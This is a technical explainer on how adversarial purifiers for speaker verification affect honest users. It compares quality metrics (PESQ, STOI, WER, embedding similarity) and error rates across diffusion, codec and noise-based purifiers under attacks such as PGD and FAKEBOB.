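The ITU deleted P.862 and its three companion documents on 5 January 2024, according to the status page for its *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)*. Its *TSB Circular 141* (2023) had explained that the original PESQ was meant for narrowband telephone calls and is unreliable with time warping, replacement of lost packets and automatic volume changes, all typical of calls over the internet and 4G networks.

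The replacement is P.863, also known as POLQA, which the ITU first approved in 2011. The status page for ITU's *Perceptual objective listening quality prediction* lists the 2018 edition as in force. P.863 also compares a recording with a clean reference, but it covers frequencies up to 20,000 Hz. According to ITU (2018), the current edition properly handles automatic volume control and slowly changing filter effects.

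Most researchers have kept using PESQ. *Navigating PESQ* (Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets, 2025) reports over 4,600 Google Scholar results for "PESQ" in 2024, and just over 100 for "POLQA". It attributes PESQ's popularity mainly to its many free implementations. The ITU supplied working code with the PESQ standard (P.862), whereas the attachment to the POLQA standard (P.863) contains written descriptions and test data.

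The free implementations do not all compute the same score. In 2018 the ITU acknowledged that the wideband version used incorrect filter values, which made its scores about 0.8 too low on average. Torcoli and colleagues report that no openly available program included the correction until they released theirs, so most published scores still use the old filter values. On their test recordings, the corrected and uncorrected scores differed by up to 1.30.

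PESQ scores from different papers are hard to compare. Before purification, attacked speech scored 4.41 in Bai, Zhang and Li's tests and 3.78 in Bai, Chen and colleagues', although both papers report wideband PESQ and the SI-SDR was almost the same, at 35.1 and 34.7 decibels. The difference could come from the software, the recordings or the way the perturbation spreads across frequencies. The 2026 paper used torchmetrics, but the 2023 paper does not name its software. A purified score of 3.5 would be 0.91 below the first unpurified score but only 0.28 below the second.

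How well PESQ agrees with listeners depends on what they are listening to. Torcoli and colleagues compared uncorrected and corrected wideband PESQ with ratings from two listening tests of methods that make dialogue louder relative to music and other sounds. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.85, and the correction changed them little. In a third test, which included a generative model tuned to raise PESQ, the correlation fell to 0.28. The model had learned to raise the score without making the speech sound better. The same could happen with a purifier trained on PESQ, so its designers would have to judge it by something else. None of the three tests covered adversarial purifiers, so even the higher correlations may not carry over to them.

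### STOI follows the rise and fall of each band

STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) estimates how much of the speech a listener would understand. It first converts both recordings to 10,000 samples per second and drops the windows in which the reference is nearly silent. It then measures the amplitude in overlapping 26-millisecond windows, in 15 bands between about 130 and 4,300 Hz, each a third of an octave wide.

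Next it takes 30 consecutive windows at a time, about 0.4 seconds of speech, and checks whether each band rises and falls in the same way in both recordings. For amplitudes x in the reference and y in the purified recording, it computes the correlation

r = Σ (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ (x − x̄)² · Σ (y − ȳ)² )

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the 30 windows. Before doing so, it scales y to the same energy as x and caps extreme values, so that one badly damaged moment does not dominate. STOI is the average of r over all bands and stretches. In principle it can be negative, but in practice it lies between 0 and 1, and an exact copy scores 1.

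Suppose one band has four windows instead of 30, and the reference amplitudes are 1, 3, 2 and 4. If the purifier flattens the last peak and returns 1, 3, 2 and 2, the correlation is 0.63. If it raises the whole band by 2 and returns 3, 5, 4 and 6, the correlation is still 1. Real noise fluctuates, so it lowers the score, but STOI is insensitive to changes that make a band steadily louder or quieter. It also excludes frequencies above 4,300 Hz, the range that added noise masks first.

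A recording can be easy to understand but unpleasant to hear. The noise lowered PESQ to 1.29 on Bai, Chen and colleagues' unattacked recordings but left STOI at 0.925. The codec output had twice the PESQ score but a slightly lower STOI of 0.914.

### Predicted listener scores and word error rate need no clean waveform

In a listening test, people rate each recording from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average rating is the recording's mean opinion score. A predicted listener score is a neural network's estimate of that average. Researchers usually take a network that has learned general features of speech from unlabelled recordings and train it further on recordings that people have rated. Bai, Chen and colleagues used a small version of one such network, wav2vec 2.0.

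The predictor receives only the purified recording, so it doesn't lower the score for a delay or a phase change, but it also can't detect whether the voice or the words have changed. A purifier that made every caller sound like the same pleasant speaker could score very well. The predictions can also be wrong for speech unlike the training recordings. For PnP-Gaussian, the average prediction on unattacked speech was 0.47, although the lowest rating a listener can give is 1.

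A predicted score is hard to interpret without the score before purification. The diffusion purifier AudioPure scored 2.01 on audiobook recordings, and SpeechTokenizer scored a similar 2.05 on attacked YouTube recordings. But the audiobook score had fallen 2.17 points, from 4.18 before any processing, while the YouTube score had fallen only 0.29, from 2.34 after the attack.

Word error rate (WER) measures whether a speech recogniser still gets the words right. A program lines up the recogniser's output with a correct transcript and counts the words that the recogniser replaced (S), left out (D) or inserted (I). With N words in the transcript,

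WER = (S + D + I) / N

If the customer says "please pay the gas bill" and the recogniser returns "please pay the gas bills now", it has replaced one word and inserted another. The word error rate (WER) is two errors divided by the five words spoken, or 40%. A lower rate is better, 0% is perfect, and the rate can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough words.

VoxCeleb1 has no transcripts, so Bai, Chen and colleagues ran the speech recogniser Whisper on the clean and purified recordings and compared the two outputs. This measures the rate at which purification changes Whisper's output, including any improvements. To measure true error rates, they used 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings, which have transcripts.

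On those recordings, the WER was 3.88% before any processing and 3.20% after added noise. The noise is unlikely to have made the words clearer. Modern recognisers handle faint noise well, and small changes in the input can alter the few mistakes they still make. The WER can therefore barely change even when a purifier does damage that is obvious on other measures. It also doesn't measure speaker identity, since a different person reading the same sentence could score 0%.

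### Embedding similarity targets the speaker's identity

To check whether a recording still sounds like the same person to a machine, researchers can compute speaker embeddings before and after purification and compare them:

similarity = e(x) · e(x̂) / ( ‖e(x)‖ · ‖e(x̂)‖ )

The measure is the cosine similarity between e(x) and e(x̂), where x is the clean recording, x̂ is the purified one and e turns a recording into an embedding. Verifiers use the same similarity to make their decisions. It runs from −1 to 1, and an exact copy scores 1. Two separate recordings of one person typically score 0.6 to 0.8. A good purifier should score well above that, because the clean and purified recordings have the same words, microphone and room.

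The result depends on who supplies the embeddings. Bai, Chen and colleagues trained their PnP purifiers to keep this similarity high, using embeddings from a fixed verifier. For the main version, each training recording added a penalty of

max(0, 0.9 − similarity)

for both its attacked and its unattacked form, so the penalty vanished once the similarity reached 0.9. If they had then reported a high similarity from the same verifier, they would only have shown that the training had worked. The purifier might have learned changes that this verifier happens to tolerate and another would not. They reported verification errors instead, and also tested the purifier with three verifiers of other designs.

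The circularity matters less if a bank only wants to know how purified speech will affect its own verifier. But it leaves the broader claim that the purifier preserves the voice unsupported. Testing that claim requires embeddings from a separate verifier that was not used to train the purifier, ideally one with a different design and different training data. Even then, a low similarity does not prove that the voice sounds different to people, because an adversarial perturbation can move an embedding a long way without any audible change.

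A verifier can make the wrong decision even when the purified recording is very similar to the original. Suppose a customer's unpurified recording scores 0.65 against her stored embedding, and the purified version has a similarity of 0.9 to the original. In angles, the recording starts 49° from the stored embedding and purification moves it by 26°. If it moves in a random direction, the new score will be about 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.59. If it moves directly away from the stored embedding, the score falls to 0.25, and a verifier with a threshold of 0.40 rejects her. An impostor's recording can likewise move towards her stored embedding. Similarity measures how far purification moved a recording but not in which direction, so researchers still have to count the verifier's errors.

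## How much accuracy do honest users lose?

The loss depends heavily on the purifier. In a 2026 comparison by Bai, Chen and colleagues, the verifier had an EER of 1.25% on unattacked speech, and the purifiers raised it to between 1.65% and 5.35%. Two of the three purifiers that raised it least left many attacks working.

### One verifier, four attacks

Bai, Chen and colleagues took their trials from the standard VoxCeleb1 test list. For each of the 40 enrolled speakers, they randomly drew 50 same-speaker and 50 different-speaker trials, for a total of 4,000. The verifier was ECAPA-TDNN, trained on VoxCeleb2, a larger collection also taken from YouTube. Each purifier processed the test recording and passed it to the unchanged verifier.

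All four attacks were impersonation attempts. Three were white-box: MI-FGSM and two versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes similar steps but doesn't carry over earlier directions. MI-FGSM and the first version of PGD could move each sample by at most 30 units, or about 0.1% of full scale if the units are those of 16-bit audio. The second version limited the perturbation's overall size. The "pooled" EER for each attack is the average of the EERs after 10, 50 and 200 steps. The attacker knew the verifier but ignored the purifier, which makes the purifiers look better than they would against an adaptive attack.

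The fourth attack was the black-box FAKEBOB, which could change each sample by up to 160 units. It is designed to push an impostor's score past a fixed threshold, so the paper reports its success rate instead of an EER.

The experiments tested three pretrained neural codecs (DAC, SpeechTokenizer and AcademiCodec), AudioPure's released diffusion model run for one step, and a version of DAP retrained for the study. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 served as a simple baseline.

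Their own purifier is called PnP, for Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor. A neural network predicts noise suited to each incoming recording. PnP mixes this with ordinary random noise and adds the mixture to the recording. In the main version, PnP-Diff, the first step of a diffusion schedule sets the proportions, so it adds about as much noise as AudioPure does. Unlike AudioPure, it skips the reverse process.

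| Purifier | Unattacked EER | Attacked EER, MI-FGSM (pooled) | FAKEBOB success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 59.08% | 76.60% |
| DAP (diffusion) | 1.65% | 19.25% | 6.40% |
| DAC (codec) | 1.70% | 13.72% | 3.33% |
| PnP-Diff (learned noise) | 1.75% | 3.58% | 3.40% |
| SpeechTokenizer (codec) | 2.50% | 7.77% | 5.67% |
| AudioPure (diffusion) | 2.90% | 3.58% | 2.87% |
| Random noise, s.d. 0.01 | 2.95% | 3.63% | 3.13% |
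| AcademiCodec (codec) | 5.35% | 7.82% | 2.40% |

DAP and DAC did the least harm to honest users but gave the weakest protection against MI-FGSM. After DAP, the EER under the 50-step attack was still 28.15%. AudioPure and random noise removed nearly all of the attack's effect, but they more than doubled the errors on unattacked speech. DAP and DAC also protected less against the two versions of PGD, with pooled EERs under attack of 11% to 18%, compared with 3% to 4% for AudioPure, random noise and PnP-Diff.

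A large loss of accuracy for honest users did not guarantee good protection. AcademiCodec more than quadrupled the unattacked EER, yet its EER under MI-FGSM, 7.82%, was more than twice AudioPure's. Much of that error came from the codec itself, since the EER after AcademiCodec was 5.35% even without an attack. The difference between the attacked and unattacked columns roughly measures how much of the attack's effect remained after purification. It was 2.5 points for AcademiCodec, 0.7 for AudioPure and 17.6 for DAP.

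PnP-Diff was an exception. It reduced accuracy for honest users about as much as DAP did, but protected as well as AudioPure. Since PnP-Diff adds about as much noise as the random-noise baseline, the difference between those two must come largely from the kind of noise.

If a bank received 100,000 honest calls a day and reset its threshold to the equal-error point for each purifier, it would turn away about 400 more customers a day with DAP than with no purifier, 1,650 more with AudioPure and 4,100 more with AcademiCodec.

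### Some of the differences are too small to rank

With 2,000 trials of each kind, an EER of 1.25% means 25 wrong rejections and 25 wrong acceptances. If the trials were independent, the standard error of such a rate would be

√(0.0125 × 0.9875 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0025

or 0.25 percentage points. This is only a guide. The formula applies to an error rate at a fixed threshold, and the trials are not really independent, because each enrolled speaker appears in 100 of them. One person with an unusual voice could account for several of the 25 errors.

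DAP, DAC and PnP-Diff produced about 33, 34 and 35 errors of each kind. Differences of one or two errors are well within chance, although Bai, Chen and colleagues write that DAP has the lowest impact on honest users. SpeechTokenizer, AudioPure and random noise, with 50 to 59 errors, are also too close to separate. The gap between the two groups is more convincing, because AudioPure's EER is 1.25 points above DAP's and the standard error of that difference is just under half a point. AcademiCodec, with 107 errors of each kind, is clearly worse than the rest.

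By the same standard, it is hard to be sure that the gentlest purifiers harm honest users, since they added only 8 to 10 errors of each kind. All the purifiers processed the same trials, which removes some of the chance variation, so the comparison is probably a little more precise than these standard errors suggest. PnP-Diff also raised the unattacked EER on all four other verifiers tested: from 1.25% to 1.75%, 0.85% to 1.20%, 0.70% to 1.00% and 0.20% to 0.35%. Each increase is small, but all four went up, so the harm is probably real.

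In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) use Doddington's rule of 30, a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 30 errors to measure an error rate with confidence. With 2,000 trials, the lowest error rate that meets this threshold is 1.5%, slightly above the 1.25% baseline for the whole table. The most accurate of the four verifiers made 4 errors of each kind before purification and 7 after it. As verifiers improve, researchers will need many more trials to detect the accuracy lost to purification.

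PnP-Diff's good result also needs some caution, because its designers ran the test. They trained it on 50-step PGD attacks against ECAPA-TDNN, using recordings from another part of VoxCeleb1, then tested it on the same verifier and collection, with that attack among the three. They gave DAP the same training data, which makes the comparison between those two fairer, but AudioPure and the codecs had no such preparation. PnP-Diff also worked against MI-FGSM and FAKEBOB, which were not in its training data. However, all the verification trials came from one collection of interviews and other YouTube speech, and telephone calls, which matter most to a bank, could give different results.

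### The same purifier can cost 2% or 40%

A purifier's training can matter more than the family it belongs to. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MDD*, tested four of the same purifiers on another ECAPA-TDNN verifier and reported far greater accuracy loss.

| Purifier | Unattacked EER, 2025 paper | Unattacked EER, 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 1.25% |
| DAP | 31.2% | 1.65% |
| DAC | 33.0% | 1.70% |
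| SpeechTokenizer | 40.6% | 2.50% |
| AcademiCodec | 51.4% | 5.35% |

The 2025 paper compares its new purifier, MDD, with codecs retrained under the same conditions: a modest set of LibriSpeech audiobooks and 10,000 training rounds of four examples each. The 2026 paper uses the codecs as their developers released them, with far more training. The four rank in the same order in both columns, but the two sets of results have little else in common. On speech processed by the retrained AcademiCodec, the verifier did no better than guessing.

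MDD hides a tenth of a recording's mel spectrogram and adds noise. A diffusion model, guided by a transcript, then fills in and cleans the spectrogram, and a vocoder turns the result back into sound. With MDD, the EER rose from 1.4% to 4.0% without an attack and fell from 73.2% to 18.0% under attack. According to the abstract, this brings verification close to its performance under clean conditions, which is hard to reconcile with an attacked EER more than ten times the original 1.4%. The comparison also favours MDD, since its developers designed the training conditions around it. A bank that downloaded a well-trained codec would be in the situation shown in the 2026 column.

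DAP is a clearer case, because three papers by overlapping groups of authors give three very different results. In the original 2023 paper, Bai, Zhang and Li reported an unattacked EER of 1.25% and an attacked EER of 3.34% under PGD. Those two figures come from different models. They had trained one for 1,000 rounds and the other for 80,000:

| DAP model | Unattacked EER | Attacked EER, PGD |
|---|---|---|
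| No purifier | 0.83% | 91.68% |
| 1,000 training rounds | 2.51% | 3.34% |
| 80,000 training rounds | 1.25% | 7.09% |

Longer training halved the accuracy loss for honest users but doubled the error rate under PGD, to 7.09%. That is still much lower than DAP's 21.85% against 50 steps of PGD in 2026.

The 2026 paper indicates that the retrained DAP left out the forward noise, which provided most of AudioPure's protection. If so, that is one likely reason it stopped fewer attacks. The training recordings also changed, from VoxCeleb2 to VoxCeleb1.

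MI-FGSM accounts for some of the rest. At 50 steps, DAP did worse against it than against either version of PGD, and the 2023 tests did not include it. Those tests used PGD, which was also used to generate DAP's training examples, and a basic iterative attack that DAP handled easily, with EERs under attack of 2.07% and 2.32%.

The 2023 results are also less precise because they rest on only 1,000 trials. An EER of 0.83% without a purifier is about four errors of each kind, and 1.25% is about six. Two tables in the paper also give different EERs without a purifier, 91.68% and 98.67%, for what appears to be the same 50-step PGD attack. The table with the higher figure gives 4.29% with DAP.

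### Earlier comparisons found the same trade-off

Before 2025, researchers had compared many simpler purifiers. The 2023 tests by Wu, Kuo and colleagues, in which no purifier did well on both unattacked and attacked speech, used a verifier with an EER of 2.88% and covered five families:

- two vocoders (Parallel WaveGAN and HiFi-GAN) and a neural codec (Encodec)
- random noise at several levels
- two speech denoisers (Demucs and FullSubNet)
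- mean, median and Gaussian filters
- quantisation

Their detection tests show which purifiers help distinguish attacked recordings from unattacked ones. For each purifier, they set a limit on the change in similarity score that only 1% of unattacked recordings exceeded. With Parallel WaveGAN, 97.5% of attacked recordings exceeded the limit, and with faint random noise 97.2% did. The figures were 45% for Demucs, 27% for the mean filter and 13% for one of the two quantisation settings. With these last three, scores for honest and attacked speech often changed by similar amounts, so the purifiers were unlikely to remove attacks without also hurting honest users. Demucs may have done so poorly because it was trained to remove noise such as traffic and chatter, not adversarial perturbations.

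Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) made an even broader comparison a year earlier in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, but for speaker identification, where a system picks the most likely speaker from a known group. They used their SpeakerGuard platform to test 22 transformations on 1,000 recordings from ten enrolled speakers. The identification system was an older type that used a statistical model instead of a neural network. The table shows some of their results when the attacker ignored the defence.

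| Transformation | Accuracy on unattacked speech | Accuracy under 100-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 0% |
| AAC compression, variable bit rate | 99.8% | 0% |
| Mean filter | 98.1% | 0% |
| AMR, a mobile-phone codec | 96.8% | 15.9% |
| Feature compression | 94.0% | 20.8% |
| Random noise | 89.2% | 81.2% |
| Quantisation | 86.8% | 67.2% |
| Median filter | 83.9% | 24.5% |

(Feature compression, a method the authors introduced, groups similar frames of acoustic features and replaces each group with its average.)

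Again, the transformations that took little or no accuracy from honest users failed completely against a strong attack. AAC did help against a much fainter attack, which used the smallest perturbation that worked, raising accuracy from 6.5% to 89.7%. Of the transformations in the table, the median filter reduced honest users' accuracy the most and gave little protection.

The losses for honest speakers partly reflect how Chen and colleagues chose their settings. They picked the one with the best score on

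R1 = 2 · A_b · A_a / (A_b + A_a)

where A_b is accuracy on unattacked speech and A_a is accuracy under attack. The formula gives the two equal importance. A bank that expects one attack in a million calls would want a gentler setting, and would accept more successful attacks in return.

Accuracy after purification was sometimes higher when the attack ran for more steps. With quantisation, accuracy was 59.8% after 50 steps of PGD and 67.2% after 100. In the 2026 tests, DAP's EER under MI-FGSM also improved, from 28.15% at 50 steps to 20.30% at 200. Optimising for longer against the verifier alone may produce a perturbation that a purifier disrupts more easily. A test that uses only the longest attack can therefore miss the most damaging one.

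### Identification makes the damage look smaller

Purification can harm verification much more than identification results suggest. Joshi and colleagues tested the same kinds of purifier on both tasks. For verification, they used about 37,000 VoxCeleb1 trials, with each test recording cut to five seconds. One purifier was the Parallel WaveGAN vocoder alone, and the other added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 before the vocoder.

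The vocoder alone raised the unattacked EER from 2.20% to 3.08%. If half the trials were same-speaker and half were different-speaker, errors rose from roughly 400 to 570, far more than chance would explain. This is one of the better-measured losses in accuracy, and the 40% relative increase equals PnP-Diff's on ECAPA-TDNN.

With the noise included, the unattacked EER rose to 21.29%. On the identification task, with 40 speakers, the same combination of noise and vocoder still allowed the system to identify the speaker correctly in 97.1% of unattacked recordings. The noise had ten times the amplitude of the noise in the 2026 comparison, and was louder than the speech in a recording with an RMS amplitude of 0.05. Enough of the voice remained to choose among 40 people, but not to decide reliably whether a claimed identity was true. The identification system's further training on noisy speech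 may explain part of this difference.

An identification system that must always choose someone also has no threshold. If purification lowers every speaker's score by the same amount, the highest score still belongs to the same person. A verifier in use compares each score with a set threshold, so the same drop can make it reject honest users.

### The EER hides the effect of a fixed threshold

All the verification EERs above apply only if the threshold is reset after purification. If a bank installs a purifier but keeps its old threshold, its customers may face much higher error rates than these.

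Suppose true speakers' and impostors' scores are normally distributed, with means of 0.64 and 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12 each. The equal-error threshold is halfway between the means, at 0.37, and the EER is 1.2%, close to ECAPA-TDNN's. The table shows three ways a purifier could shift the scores by 0.05.

| Effect of the purifier | EER | False rejections at 0.37 | False acceptances at 0.37 |
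|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Lowers true speakers' scores | 2.1% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| Raises impostors' scores | 2.1% | 1.2% | 3.3% |
| Lowers all scores | 1.2% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

In the second row, the EER rises by less than one percentage point, but false rejections rise by more than two. This is plausible because, if purification moves speaker embeddings in random directions and the purified recordings have a similarity of 0.92 to the originals, a score of 0.64 falls to about 0.59, while a score of 0.10 hardly changes. The third row has the same EER as the second, but customers keep their access and the bank lets in nearly three times as many impostors. In the last row, the EER does not change, although the bank locks out nearly three times as many customers.

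Banks also tend to need a stricter threshold than the equal-error point. To hold false acceptances to one in a thousand in this example, the bank would need a threshold of about 0.47. It would then reject 8% of true speakers without purification, and 16% if purification lowered their scores by 0.05. That is an increase of 8 percentage points in the false rejection rate, compared with 0.8 points in the EER for the same purifier.

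The other common summary, the minimum detection cost, has the same limitation, because "minimum" means that the researchers choose the threshold after seeing the scores. It does weigh the two kinds of error by how serious each one is and how often each kind of trial occurs, which is closer to a bank's concerns. But Bai, Zhang and Li used weights that assume only 1% of attempts come from the true speaker, while nearly all of a bank's callers are honest.

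The FAKEBOB results in the 2026 comparison do use a fixed threshold, but they count successful attacks and leave out rejected customers. That makes a low figure ambiguous. A purifier could cut FAKEBOB's success by removing the perturbation or simply by lowering everyone's scores, as in the last row above. AcademiCodec has the lowest success rate in the table, at 2.40%, and also the highest unattacked EER. Without the false rejection rate at the same threshold, it's impossible to know how many honest users the bank would have to turn away to get that protection. (The lead itself is slight. The published percentages fit a total of 1,500 attempts, in which case rates between 2.40% and 3.40% are too close to rank.)

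A bank can avoid much of this problem by passing ordinary, unattacked recordings through the purifier and resetting the verifier's threshold based on the results. Bai, Chen and colleagues count it as an advantage of purification over detection that it needs no threshold calibration, but this is true only of the detector's threshold. The verifier still has its own, and the EERs in their comparison apply to a bank that has reset it. Resetting would fully restore accuracy in the last row of the example. In the second and third rows, the purifier has brought customers' and impostors' scores closer together, so resetting would only divide the errors between rejected customers and accepted impostors.

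## How much distortion can a verifier absorb before its errors rise?

When researchers gradually increase one distortion, a verifier's errors on unattacked speech usually start to rise at the mildest setting they try. The early increases are small and easy to miss in a test of a thousand trials, but they are clear in a test of half a million. The errors climb much faster at stronger settings.

### Random noise, one level at a time

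Random noise is the easiest purifier to study this way because its strength is a single number, its standard deviation. Bai, Chen and colleagues tried three noise levels in their 2026 comparison. Bai, Zhang and Li tried five in 2023, on an ECAPA-TDNN verifier they trained themselves. The attacked EERs in the table are for 50 steps of MI-FGSM in the 2026 study and 50 steps of PGD in the 2023 study.

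| Noise s.d. | Approximate SNR | Unattacked EER, 2026 | Attacked EER, 2026 | Unattacked EER, 2023 | Attacked EER, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.25% | 69.35% | 0.83% | 91.68% |
| 0.002 | 26 dB | – | – | 1.16% | 23.19% |
| 0.005 | 18 dB | 2.20% | 4.75% | 1.55% | 5.61% |
| 0.01 | 12 dB | 2.95% | 3.80% | 2.28% | 3.73% |
| 0.02 | 6 dB | 4.35% | 5.30% | 3.68% | 4.76% |
| 0.05 | −2 dB | – | – | 9.73% | 9.52% |

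The values in the SNR column are estimates based on the SI-SDR of 12.42 decibels that Bai, Chen and colleagues measured at a standard deviation of 0.01, minus 6 decibels each time the standard deviation doubles. For random noise, SI-SDR and SNR are nearly the same. Individual recordings lie well above or below these averages.

On unattacked speech, the two studies agree well. Each doubling of the noise multiplied the EER by between 1.3 and 1.6, with no flat stretch followed by a sudden jump in either column. Even at 0.05, where the noise is louder than the speech, the verifier decided about nine trials in ten correctly.

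The results for mild distortion are the least certain in the table. With 1,000 trials, the increase from 0.83% to 1.16% is about two extra errors of each kind, which could easily be chance. The first increase in the 2026 column is more convincing because it added about 19 errors of each kind to the original 25, a little over twice the standard error of the difference.

*Input Representation, Not Model Size or Pretraining Scale, Shapes Speaker Verification Robustness* (2026), a study of verifiers on damaged speech, uses a better check. It randomly resamples the speakers 2,000 times, keeping each speaker's trials together, and recalculates the change in EER each time. It treats a change as real only if the middle 95% of the results exclude zero. This allows for the possibility that one unusual voice caused several of the errors. Neither purification paper gives such intervals.

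### Why attacked speech gets worse again

The attacked EER falls as the noise grows, reaches its lowest value near 0.01 in both studies, and then rises. This U shape combines errors caused by what is left of the attack with errors caused by the purifier's own damage to the speech. The unattacked EER measures the second kind.

In the 2023 study, the gap between the attacked and unattacked EERs, a rough measure of what remains of the attack, was 22.0 percentage points at a noise level of 0.002, then 4.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points at the next three levels. At 0.05 it was −0.2 points, a difference of about one error, so the attack no longer had a meaningful effect. The EER was still 9.5% because the noise alone caused that many errors. Beyond the noise level where the attacked EER is lowest, more noise removes very little more of the attack but continues to damage the speech.

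The best noise level depends on the attack. Against a 10-step MI-FGSM attack, the EER was 2.70% at a noise level of 0.005, 3.15% at 0.01 and 5.10% at 0.02, so the faintest noise gave the best protection and did the least harm. A defender who chooses the level that works best against a 50-step attack therefore adds more noise to honest users' speech than weaker attacks require.

In 2021, Joshi and colleagues found in speaker identification tests that, as a rule of thumb, noise needed a standard deviation about ten times the attacker's limit on each sample to withstand an iterative attack. Both sweeps above used a limit of 30 units, or about 0.0009 of full scale. Ten times that is 0.009, close to the noise level at which both EERs under attack were lowest.

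If the rule holds more widely, the attacker determines how much noise the defender needs. An attacker who doubled the size of the perturbation would force the defender to raise the noise to about 0.02, and the unattacked EER in the 2026 study would rise from 2.95% to 4.35%. However, the rule fails for the black-box attack FAKEBOB. With FAKEBOB's limit of 160 units, the rule calls for noise of about 0.05, but noise of only 0.005 cut the attack's success rate from 76.60% to 4.07%. Its perturbations may be easier to disrupt because FAKEBOB has to estimate the gradient from the verifier's responses.

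FAKEBOB's results also have no U shape. The attack's success rate kept falling as the noise grew, to 3.13% at 0.01 and 2.53% at 0.02. This rate doesn't count legitimate users who are rejected, so more noise can look better even when it makes the verifier reject them.

Repeating a purifier that rebuilds speech can also raise errors. Bai, Zhang and Li tested TERA, a self-supervised model that reconstructs the verifier's acoustic features, with one pass and with apparently nine passes in a row. One pass harmed verification of unattacked speech more than the loudest random noise did, and the extra passes raised the unattacked EER from 20.9% to 35.8%. The extra passes lowered the EER under PGD from 48.4% to 42.4%, but raised it from 26.5% to 39.5% under the basic iterative method, a weaker attack in these tests.

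The amount of distortion poorly predicts a verifier's errors when the kinds of distortion differ. PnP-Diff, the 2026 study's learned-noise purifier, adds about three and a half times as much noise with two steps as with one. On attacked speech, the second step lowered the SI-SDR from 13.09 to 3.67 decibels. But the EER on unattacked speech rose only from 1.75% to 2.40%, below the 2.95% for random noise at about a third of the amplitude. This may be because PnP-Diff was trained against the same verifier.

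### Diffusion steps add noise, and the noise does most of the work

Bai, Chen and colleagues ran AudioPure, a diffusion purifier, with one, two and three diffusion steps, which correspond to noise of roughly 0.010, 0.017 and 0.024. They then repeated the test without the denoising half of the process, passing the noisy recording straight to the verifier. The attack was again 50 steps of MI-FGSM.

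| Steps | Unattacked EER, full AudioPure | Unattacked EER, noise only | Attacked EER, full AudioPure | Attacked EER, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90% | 2.80% | 3.85% | 4.05% |
| 2 | 4.35% | 4.15% | 4.70% | 4.90% |
| 3 | 6.40% | 5.70% | 7.00% | 5.95% |

The added noise accounts for almost all of both the protection and the damage, so for this verifier, a step of AudioPure is mainly another way to set the noise level. The reverse process restored none of the accuracy lost for honest users and barely changed the protection. The noise-only figures also fit the earlier sweep, in which random noise of 0.01 and 0.02 gave unattacked EERs of 2.95% and 4.35%.

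The reverse process seems to do harm at three steps, but the evidence is weak. It added 14 errors of each kind in 2,000 unattacked trials and 21 in the attacked ones, differences of at most about 1.3 standard errors. The smaller differences at one and two steps are probably due to chance. The paper's supplement reports what looks like the same attacked test of the full purifier, but gives EERs of 5.10% at two steps and 6.85% at three, compared with 4.70% and 7.00% in the main table. The purifier draws new random noise on every run, so repeating a test can shift the result by more than the gap between the two versions.

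The reverse process also takes nearly all the computing time. With one step, the full purifier took 0.078 seconds per second of speech, while adding the noise alone took 0.007. With three steps, the full purifier took 0.212 seconds.

A third version kept only the rescaling from the diffusion formula, and both EERs were the same as without a purifier. This result was almost inevitable, because three steps reduce the amplitude by only about 0.03%.

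AudioPure is only one model, and a denoiser better suited to the task might repair more of the distortion. Bai, Chen and colleagues trained one specifically to remove PnP-Diff's noise, the closest thing in their study to ordinary speech enhancement. It did not help the verifier either. The EER rose from 1.75% to 2.35% without an attack and from 4.45% to 5.45% under attack. Both increases could be due to chance, but a repair should have lowered the EER. A verifier trained on noisy speech may not need a denoiser, and no denoiser can restore information about the speaker that the noise has destroyed.

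### Codecs without an attacker

Speech codecs distort recordings even when there is no attacker, so engineers have other reasons to measure how much distortion a verifier tolerates. In *Analysis of Speaker Verification Performance Trade-offs with Neural Audio Codec Transmission*, Thakur, Yip and Chng (2025) compressed the VoxCeleb1 test recordings at several bitrates with Encodec, a neural codec, and Opus, a conventional codec common in internet calls. They then scored the recordings with three unmodified verifiers. The results below are for ECAPA-TDNN on the standard list of 37,611 trials, where its EER without compression was 0.86%.

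| Bitrate (kilobits per second) | EER with Encodec | EER with Opus |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1.51% | 1.10% |
| 12 | 1.72% | 1.44% |
| 6 | 2.28% | 6.38% |
| 3 | 4.12% | 11.61% |
| 1.5 | 10.29% | 11.75% |

With Encodec, each halving of the bitrate raised the error rate by about three times as much as the halving before it. The increases were 0.21, 0.56, 1.84 and 6.17 percentage points. Going from no compression to 24 kilobits per second added 0.65 points, which doesn't fit that pattern and probably comes from having a network regenerate the waveform at all. Thakur and colleagues suggest that neural codecs use their extra bits to preserve how the speech sounds to people, not the fine differences between speakers.

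Unlike random noise, Opus compression causes a sudden jump in EER, which more than quadrupled when the bitrate fell from 12 to 6 kilobits per second. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to the codec switching to a mode that discards everything above 4 kHz at low bitrates. The jump therefore reflects a sudden increase in distortion rather than a limit to the verifier's tolerance. The two lowest Opus settings have almost the same EER, probably because Opus was designed for 6 kilobits per second and above. Traditional telephone lines also discard frequencies above 4 kHz, but 6.38% is not an estimate for a telephone call, because coding at such a low bitrate also damages the frequencies that remain.

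The mildest setting, Opus at 24 kilobits per second, is the best test of whether a verifier can absorb any distortion without making more errors. On an extended list of 579,818 trials, it raised ECAPA-TDNN's EER from 0.96% to 1.10%. If half the trials were same-speaker, that is about 400 more false acceptances and 400 more false rejections. The EER also rose for the other two verifiers, and on all three trial lists. A difference this small would not be visible in either of the noise sweeps.

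Distortion raises errors more when voices are hard to tell apart. On a third list, made up of more difficult pairs, Encodec at 24 kilobits per second raised the EER from 1.85% to 3.27%, an increase of 1.42 points, compared with 0.65 on the standard list. At 1.5 kilobits per second, the EER reached 19.46%. A purifier may therefore look safer when tested on randomly chosen impostors than on impostors who already sound like the customer.

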